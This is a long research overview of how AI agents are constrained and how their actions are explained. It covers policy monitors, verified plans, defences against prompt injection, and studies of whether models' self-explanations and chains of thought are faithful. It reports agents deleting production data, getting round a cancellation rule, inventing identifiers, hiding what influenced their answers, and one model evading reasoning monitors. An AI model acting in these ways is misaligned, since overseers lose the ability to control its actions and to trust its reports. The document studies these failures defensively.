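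The facts can also change between the check and the action, for instance if a manager withdraws an approval. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* by forcing such changes on a real database. When software checked the conditions first and wrote to the database afterwards, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When the database tested the conditions as part of the write itself, there were no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials. But this did not stop any of the five other hazards that the conditions left out.

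A cruder check rejected every request if the record had changed since the agent read it. This was equally safe on the declared conditions, but it blocked 80% of the requests in which the change was harmless. When the check relied on the model to write in its request the version number the agent had read, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models often wrote the wrong number.

Only Railway can change how its servers delete a volume, so PocketOS could not have made its rule part of the deletion itself. A check on PocketOS's side would always have left a short time before the deletion in which the label could change. This risk is minor for a label that almost never changes.

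The last condition is that the reviewer judges well. A reviewer who reads the agent's description, "delete the broken staging volume", may well approve it. The approval screen should show facts from the provider's records, including the volume's label and whether any backup would survive. Even then, a tired or hurried reviewer can approve the wrong deletion, and the check will allow it because the policy permits approved deletions.

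### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

Another weakness of the rule above is that an approval from March would still permit a deletion in October. In *Agenra*, an approval covers one exact call and works once. The monitor marks it as used before the tool runs, so a failed attempt uses it up too. If the agent produces an identical file again, it needs a new approval to send it.

Agenra's monitor runs functions written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write machine-checked proofs. Many of the proofs are about the functions that check live calls, which is better than proving things about a separate description of them. They still depend on information and judgements from outside:

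| What Lean proves | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|
| Every permitted call fits both the user's permissions and the application's own limits | The permissions express what the owner wants |
| A call that needs approval uses up a matching approval that nobody has used before | The reviewer was right to approve it |
| If a rule requires an argument to come from a particular tool, it did | The tool does what its declaration states |
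| Confidential data cannot reach an outside recipient without a declared release step, for the kinds of transfer covered | Source labels are correct, every dependency is recorded, and the release step removes the secrets |

Users must also trust the Python layer and Lean's compiler, since a fault in either could make the framework run a different call from the one Lean checked. The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time.

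The proofs also address a problem that a company might not expect, which is that widening a permission can block a legitimate action and allow an unwanted one. Suppose the policy permits one deletion of file B and, further down the list, one deletion of file A. The monitor uses the first permission that fits and still has uses left. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. It can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

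Agenra includes a tool that checks whether a new policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. In a test on 51 policy changes written by the researchers, the tool certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A certified policy can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every old sequence, but it also lets the agent send the report twice.

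### CaMeL and the origin of data

A request can satisfy every permission even if an attacker caused it by planting an instruction in an email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which addresses this problem by tracking where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL uses two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing the contents of emails or documents. The other extracts facts from them but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program attaches a record to each value of its sources and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call.

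Suppose the office manager asks the agent to send the accounts to the accountant, whose address is in the latest email. An instruction planted in that email cannot add a deletion to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The attacker could still replace the address, but the system records that it came from an email, and a policy can require the manager's confirmation before the agent sends the accounts there.

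Someone still has to write that policy. CaMeL also does not stop text planted in an email from making a summary misleading, because that text changes what the user reads without changing any action. And it gives little protection against a mistake by the model that writes the program, because every value in a mistaken request can come from a trusted source. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, as far as anyone has reported.

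*Agenra* describes using both systems to enforce the rules for one task, which was to send a cleaned-up report to one person, once. The researchers had to add their own tracking of the recipient, the number of sends and the approval to CaMeL's policy engine. With these additions, both versions gave the correct answer in all 416 test cases. A company can therefore combine tracking where data came from with limits and approvals, but the tracking does not replace them.

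### Soteria's verified plans

A check that only rejects requests can leave an agent stuck halfway through a job, for instance after cancelling a customer's old booking but before making the new one. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by verifying a plan before the agent calls any tool.

A language model writes the plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. Soteria translates this plan into Dafny, the verifier used for the PocketFlow proof. Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

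In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The model's plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking was made within the last 24 hours. The airline also requires a check that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation without this check, so Soteria rejects the plan and returns the violated rule to the model. The model has eight tries to repair the plan.

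The agent can then see the remaining steps of the plan as it works. It may depart from them, so a monitor also checks each call against the same rules before it runs. If the model never produces a plan that fully passes verification, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor to check the rest.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and general computer work, and found no policy violations. The share of tasks completed without a violation was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, this share rose from 56% to 88% on the airline tasks and from 46.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks.

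The higher success rate is more informative than the count of zero violations. He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced, so a working monitor made zero almost certain. They also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The count is good evidence that the monitor worked, but not that the rules covered the airline's whole policy.

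In one run that He and colleagues recorded without any checks, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their published cancellation rule tests only whether the reservation is in business class, so it appears to allow the workaround if the agent also checks for flights already flown. An agent with permission to edit labels could do much the same to PocketOS by marking the production volume as staging before deleting it.

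On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan led to 13 violations, and verifying the plan reduced them only to 10. The monitor prevented all of them and raised success from 50% to 60%. So the guarantee comes from the monitor's run-time check, and the plan mainly helps the agent find a permitted way to finish.

Some of the results are also weaker than the average. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three tries at each plan, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of airline tasks and AgentSpec, a rule checker without verified plans, on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the general computer tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% with no checks but 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria still did better on tasks completed without a violation, because only 11.6% of the unchecked runs completed the task without one.

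An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it, because the model writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. The general computer tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria reduced their cost from 97 cents to 43 cents per task. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks. The businesses were simulated and had short policy documents, so a real company's rules would probably take much longer.

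### How often harmless work sets off a rule

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Singh also used, and from STAC, a collection of attacks in which each step looks harmless. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings.

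The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. The paper confirms that they also fired on 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs (36 of 123, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%), all by one model, GPT-4o. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

The 29.3% is a poor estimate of how often such rules would interrupt work in an office. In each AgentDojo run, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule that required approval for payments flagged every payment. The rules fired on 79.2% of harmless banking runs, where payments are normal, but on only 11.1% of harmless travel runs. They would fire less often in an office that recorded approvals, though people would have to spend time giving approvals. Kekatos and colleagues did not run the agents again, so nobody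 knows how many of the 36 tasks would have failed.

A more specific rule flagged only payments to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account records. It reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, or from 11 runs to six, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But an attacker can write text that looks like an account record. One such planted line made the rule accept 94% of the payments it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the bank's lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

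### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. They conclude that enforcement reduces safe success, based on the experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions but agents rarely finished a task both safely and correctly. They rate the certainty of this claim, which rests on one study, as "Very Low".

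That study is *The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), and its results do not show the loss. The agents hardly ever succeeded safely in the first place:

| Model and tasks | Safe success without the checker | Safe success with it | All successes without the checker | All successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
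| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe success never fell with the checker added, and overall success fell in only one of the four settings. The checker was the same language model that ran the agent, so the study cannot show how a fixed rule would perform. After three refusals in a row, the checker let the next step through anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

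The main problem was that the agents made up information. In the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of runs. When one customer did not want to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest that software should reject any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier result. They use "verifier tax" mainly for the overhead of checking. With checking, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

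Reddy and colleagues found that checks can increase task success. They added four fixed rules to an agent running GPT-4o mini on simulated airline tasks, and its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second, larger set of runs showed almost the same gain. The airline's tools carried out any correctly formed request, even if it broke policy, so a wrong cancellation could ruin a task without producing an error message. The check blocked such cancellations, which gave the agent a chance to do something else.

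Nearly all of this gain came from one rule about cancellations, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another rule was right only 5% of the time. The checks also added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. A company that installs such checks should therefore count each rule's correct and mistaken refusals, because a good overall average can hide a rule that mostly blocks legitimate work.

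Reddy and colleagues designed their software to let a request through if a check crashes. This avoids interrupting harmless tasks, but it would be wrong for a strict prohibition, because a crash in the check for PocketOS's volumes would have permitted the deletion.

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Soteria improved results on customer service but worsened them on general computer work, so the evidence does not support a single figure for how much these defences reduce task completion. The effect depends on the task, how precise the rules are, and whether the agent has a permitted way to continue.

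### Formal rules and plain-language rules

Companies can now buy or download both formal policy checkers and tools in which a language model does the judging. Cedar, Amazon's policy language, is formal. In Cedar, the rule for PocketOS could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"volumeDelete", resource)
when { resource.environment == "production" }
unless { context.approvalRecorded };
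```

A matching `forbid` rule overrides any rule that permits the action. Cedar does not keep a history of approvals, so the application has to supply `approvalRecorded` along with the volume's label. Cedar cannot verify either value. Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox, also has formal rules and a prover for them.

With Google's semantic policies, which the company released as a preview in November 2026, the customer instead writes a rule in ordinary language, and a second language model judges whether the agent's action complies with it.

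A formal rule allows proof because it has one exact meaning. A solver can check whether the policy would permit any possible request to delete a production volume without a recorded approval. If the solver proves that no such request would be permitted, the owner has a guarantee about the policy before any agent runs.

When a language model judges whether an action breaks a rule such as "do not delete anything important", no comparable formula defines the right answer. The model's verdict may change if someone rewords the request, and an attacker may be able to influence the text it reads. A proof could establish that the framework always follows the verdict, but it would have to hold for any verdict, as the PocketFlow proof holds for any action. Only tests can provide evidence that the verdicts are right, as with the classifier in Claude Code's "auto" mode.

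A comparison by He and colleagues included a judge of this kind, though not Google's. It used GPT-5.4-mini, the same model as the agent, to check each call against the airline's written policy. Over five runs of the 50 airline tasks, violations averaged 30.6 per run without checks, 21.2 with the judge and 4.4 with AgentSpec's formal rules. The comparison somewhat favours AgentSpec, because the researchers counted violations of formal rules and gave AgentSpec a translation of those same rules. A better model might also judge calls more accurately.

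Plain-language rules are useful where nobody can write a formal one, for example against deceptive messages like those AISI's agent sent. Kekatos and colleagues found formal rules to be of limited use on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes unsafe advice, misinformation and leaks of private information. Their general rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones.

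A language model can also apply a rule to a case the rule's author did not foresee. A second model might have recognised that the PocketOS agent's rule against destructive git commands also applied to deleting a volume, or might have missed this, as the agent did.

A company can use both kinds of rule, as long as the language model can only add refusals. A deletion can then happen only if the formal policy allows it, so the proof still holds. If the model could also override a formal refusal, an attacker would only have to manipulate the model to get a deletion approved, and the proof would no longer protect the database.

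## Asking a model why it acted: the planted-cue experiment

A policy checker can record that an agent tried to delete a production volume, but not why. The obvious way to find out is to ask the agent, as Jer Crane did after the PocketOS deletion. The answer is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account the model gives after acting. If the explanation is wrong and a developer trusts it, they will fix the wrong thing and leave the real cause in place.

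### A new computation on an old record

To answer a question like Crane's, a model works from one long text containing its rules, the record of the session (including the deletion) and the question. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees that the computation producing the answer uses whatever drove the deletion. The model may instead construct a plausible story from the text.

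The PocketOS confession could be a story of that kind. It lists rules that the agent broke and says that the agent guessed instead of checking. Another model could have written the same thing from the same rules and a log showing a deletion with no check before it. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. The confession may be accurate without that link, and nobody can tell from the text whether the link exists.

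*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested for such a link using temperature, the randomness setting. A model wrote a sentence and then estimated its temperature. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence often reported a high temperature even when it was low. They were also no better at estimating their own temperature than other models given the same request and sentence.

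Sometimes a model has no reason for its action. The toy customer-service agent occasionally denies a request only because of the random draw, which takes place in the sampling software, outside the model. If someone asks the agent why it denied the request, it will probably still give a sensible reason.

People also often make up explanations of their own behaviour, a finding that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) attributes to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson.

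### An expert who names the wrong answer

Nobody can mark the PocketOS confession right or wrong, because nobody knows what caused the deletion. Eftekharizadeh avoided this problem by planting a cause. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once with an added sentence stating that "a domain expert" had concluded that the answer was, say, (C). The expert's answer was always wrong. The effect of the sentence is the difference between the two runs:

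$$\text{effect} = P(\text{expert's answer} \mid \text{sentence}) - P(\text{expert's answer} \mid \text{no sentence})$$

The subtraction is necessary because the three models in the main analysis chose the same wrong answer about 22% of the time even without the expert's sentence. Eftekharizadeh then showed each model the question, the expert's sentence and the expert's answer, presented that answer as the model's own, and asked why the model had chosen it.

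| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's answer | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37% |

When the question included the sentence, Qwen3-1.7B gave the expert's answer about 90% of the time, so the sentence probably accounted for about three quarters of those answers. Yet fewer than 2% of the model's explanations mentioned the expert. The model could have named the expert by rereading the question, which still contained the sentence.

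The 6.43% figure for Qwen3-8B overstates how often the model mentioned the expert after choosing the expert's answer. Eftekharizadeh asked for an explanation of the expert's answer even when the model had chosen a different one. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it had chosen the expert's answer.

These counts are fairly reliable. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a word search had flagged, then searched the rest with much wider lists of terms and found only eight missed mentions among 8,464 explanations. Seven of those eight explanations stopped just before the word for the expert, because the experiment cut every explanation off after 48 tokens, or a few dozen words. Longer explanations might have mentioned the expert more often, though the expert was rarely the first reason a model gave.

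### What the internal tests could establish

When an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the model may have ignored the expert's sentence while explaining itself, or the sentence may have influenced the explanation anyway. The text would be the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

The first test was meant to find a small set of the model's components that carried the expert's influence into the explanation, but it was not sensitive enough to identify any. The second test copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This changed the probabilities of the explanation's next word, but by almost the same amount whichever answer the expert had named (0.194 and 0.189). Eftekharizadeh traced the change to a misalignment between the two texts and, after correcting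 it, found that the expert's choice of answer made no detectable difference.

The third test was the most precise. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers, that recorded which answer the expert had named. On questions not used to find it, the direction accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation it was supposed to predict. The information was clearly present in the model, but that does not show that the explanation used it. To check, Eftekharizadeh erased that part of the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured the effect on the first word of the explanation:

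$$\Delta = \frac{\text{shift caused by the edit}}{\text{shift caused by changing the expert's answer}}$$

A $\Delta$ of 1 would mean the edit had as much effect as rewriting the expert's sentence. The largest value was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B. The effect was tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero, and erasing a random direction of a similar kind did not reproduce it. Many researchers would have taken this as evidence that the explanation drew on the planted cause.

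However, Eftekharizadeh also ran a stricter control, repeating the whole fitting procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which answer the expert had named. The resulting direction should carry no information about the expert's choice, yet erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. This failed a rule fixed in advance, which required the upper end of the confidence interval for the control's share to be below half. Most of the apparent evidence could therefore have come from the fitting procedure itself. The control is imperfect, because scrambling also changed which pairs of answers the fitting compared.

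The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass one version of the third test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced part of the activations instead of erasing it. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as the edits along the scrambled direction, so this difference in size may explain the result.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cause is "not established", which is weaker than saying the models have no access. The third test edited one direction at one position in the text, in an early layer chosen because the expert's answer was easiest to read there. Its negative result does not rule out that the explanation uses the same information in another layer, across several positions or in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

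The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Eftekharizadeh turned off written reasoning in the two Qwen models. The results are good evidence that an explanation can omit a powerful cause stated in the prompt, but weak evidence about how often Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model would do so. The evidence is especially weak for causes that are tendencies from training rather than sentences in the prompt.

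### Models that detect a planted thought

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a cause directly in the activations, a method called concept injection:

1. Record the activations when the model is asked about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
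2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the concept's numbers to the activations while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identifies it correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, but by the formula for clean runs its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement cannot explain the result. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the set-up, two of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

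Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Crane's question. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that its answer drew on earlier activations and not only on the visible text. Nobody could establish that link for the PocketOS confession. The experiment also shows that a model can claim an intention that somebody else put there.

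Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent other details, such as how an injected thought feels. Singh and colleagues question whether detecting an injection is introspection. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and only told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which could detect real injections, often labelled these trials as injections. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, the models could not reliably tell the two apart.

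The models may therefore have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. Even a general signal that something is odd would be internal, but it would do little to explain why an agent deleted a volume.

### Training a model to explain itself

Training can improve self-reports. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model, trained on records of that behaviour, could predict it. The first model apparently had information about itself that those records did not contain.

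In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?" They took the correct answers from the model's behaviour before this training. A second training objective kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original, but the behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some of the training answers no longer described what the model would do.

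Where the model's old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it usually described the new behaviour, whereas it would have described the old if it had only memorised those answers. It described the new behaviour in 79% of such cases on multiple-choice questions with a hint, 82% on moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% on decisions to refuse a request. The researchers also taught a model new behaviour on nonsense questions without teaching it to explain that behaviour. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of those questions, and for 79.8% of similar ones it had never seen.

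Experiments on the model's internals partly support this. When Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question to another, the copies that changed the model's answer most also tended to change its explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89. Eftekharizadeh could not establish a comparable link in the same model without this training. But the two experiments measured different things, and part of the 0.89 correlation may come from components that affect everything the model writes. Without the second training objective, the correlation was still 0.53, even though the explanations described the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

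This is the most encouraging evidence that self-explanations could become useful, but it comes from a very restricted setting. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of task, and in each question they pointed to the cue that might matter. Someone investigating a deletion doesn't know which of thousands of lines in a session to ask about. The researchers were also able to score the answers only because they removed each cue and ran the model again.

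### The most fluent self-criticism

An explanation can correctly describe a fault without being evidence of good judgement. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer, so a model that associated formal writing with adults would get it wrong.

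Without further context, DeepSeek V4 matched 23% of the answers correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average reported confidence of 88%. It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation, both in these sessions and in others that gave the models more context. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It opened 108 of the 114 by thanking the user.

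The amount of self-criticism seems to reflect a model's style more than its accuracy. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as the model with the most mistakes, with 25% correct, but used a self-critical word in only two of 114 explanations. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and used one in 18 of 96.

The study was small, with only three texts, which Lee chose so that the writing style would mislead. Lee also counted words without judging what each explanation meant. DeepSeek V4's explanations may well have been correct about the stereotype, but they came after Lee had revealed the answers, and each session began afresh, so a good diagnosis in one could not improve the next. It would be a mistake to treat those 68 explanations as a sign of reliability, and an owner who restores an agent's access because it seems to understand its error is making the same mistake.

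A model's reports during a task can also depend on wording. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading commercial models of late 2025 an impossible task, submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt. The models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool was described as clearing "processing strain" but did nothing for the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. Szeider allows that reading about relief may have changed the models' internal state. Even then, a developer could not use the ratings to tell whether the work was going well.

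### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is part of the model's input when it produces the action, so it can help cause the action. That makes it better evidence of why the model acted than an explanation written afterward.

A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the answer options biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order and included detailed arguments for wrong answers. In another case, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

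*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that studies of newer reasoning models found the same kind of omission. The models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, so its reasoning for at least one of those answers must be faulty.

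How much the reasoning reveals also depends on the model. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models were supposed to stay faithful to a source but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning contained an argument for the override, for example that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the override. A person reading Claude's reasoning could at least see that it had set the source aside, though the argument might sound so responsible that the reader would overlook the override.

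Developers can train models to disclose more. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training reward intended to make a model's answer depend more closely on its written reasoning. In its published examples, a model trained this way mentioned the hint that had changed its answer, while a model trained with an earlier method switched to the same answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers already knew about these hints, so the examples don't show whether the training would also reveal a cause nobody had thought of.

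Some of the newest models have become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading this monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so, but that the results show a need for methods beyond reading the reasoning.

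Any reasoning the PocketOS agent wrote before it sent the request would therefore be more informative than its confession, but could still omit the real cause. If the reasoning mentioned the broken credential, for example, an investigator could repair the credential in a copy of the session and run the agent again to see whether it still tried to delete the volume.

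## Finding the cause by experiment: CHIVE and model forensics

An investigator could do a counterfactual test on the PocketOS incident by repairing the credential in a copy of the session and running the agent again. The investigator changes only one thing and compares how often the behaviour occurs over many runs of each version, without relying on the model's own account. Eftekharizadeh measured the effect of the expert's sentence this way, but had planted the sentence and so knew what to remove. After a real incident, the investigator first has to search the session for a possible cause to change.

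### How CHIVE searches for a cause

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows programme published CHIVE, a system that automates this search. *Would this change your answer?* describes a mistake that Google's Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a script. The script had a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which computes `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that the function returns 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

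When the investigating agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b` and left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered it, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of doing the arithmetic.

CHIVE gets to such a result in four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, and about 9% are records of agents at work.
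2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigator agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model under study answers again, and CHIVE measures how far the rate has moved.
4. An independent judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

An investigation costs one to two dollars. Many of the causes look harmless. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its standing instructions required it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. A developer who wrote the rule to keep the output tidy would have little reason to suspect it.

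The researchers trust the measured rates more than the written explanations, many of which they expect to be incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. They leave out edits that fall in between. The wide gap is sensible because, with 30 responses on each side, chance can easily produce a difference of a dozen points.

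The results are also limited to common behaviour, because an edit can't lower a rate by 50 points unless the rate was already at least 50%. If an agent deletes a database in one session out of 1,000, 30 reruns have only a 3% chance of including at least one deletion.

### Three tools that read activations

If a tool could read the cause directly from a model's activations, nobody would need to rerun anything. The researchers tested three such tools:

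- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about the activations it receives.
- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activations at one position in the text into a short description in English.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into a few components from a large learned set, each with a label.

Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given claim was true, for example that renaming the parameters would change Gemma's answer. In some versions of the test, it could also query one of the tools up to five times.

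None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two models under study, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but the predictions still did not improve.

The tools sometimes helped. In the `randomNum` case, the NLA's description mentioned "a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases a tool missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both anyway. The NLA explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims.

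All three tools had been useful in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents with an NLA were better at investigating an intentionally misaligned model than agents without one. In an altered model, a concept that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, is often active, and a tool can detect it. Gemma's error came from two words in its prompt, so there was no hidden concept for the tools to find.

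The negative result has limits. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a more complicated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, might show up more clearly inside the model. Anthropic also uses these tools mainly for questions that no rerun can settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. But the researchers acknowledge that failing on simple, checkable causes is a bad sign for harder ones, and they conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone confirms them by intervening.

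A fallback is to use the tools to suggest possible causes, which experiments can then check. In four published cases where an NLA had suggested the cause, the researchers found that Opus could guess it each time from a description of the behaviour alone. The sample is small, and guessing is easier once someone has chosen which behaviour to describe, but the NLAs contributed less than the original accounts suggest.

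### Identifying a state without explaining it

The way an NLA is trained may explain part of this. One model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for a close match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a close match shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. Such text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

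Two clerks could agree to write "blue" on every file about payments. The second clerk would always fetch the right file even though none of the files is blue, so training that rewards only the fetching would never correct the label. Anthropic first trains the describing model on summaries of the preceding text and penalises it for drifting from that style. These steps keep the model's sentences readable, but neither checks whether the sentences are true.

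Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by intervening. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They replaced that component with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", so the component probably did represent the state. Such tests take a lot of human work for each prompt, so a tool that simply writes an answer in English is attractive.

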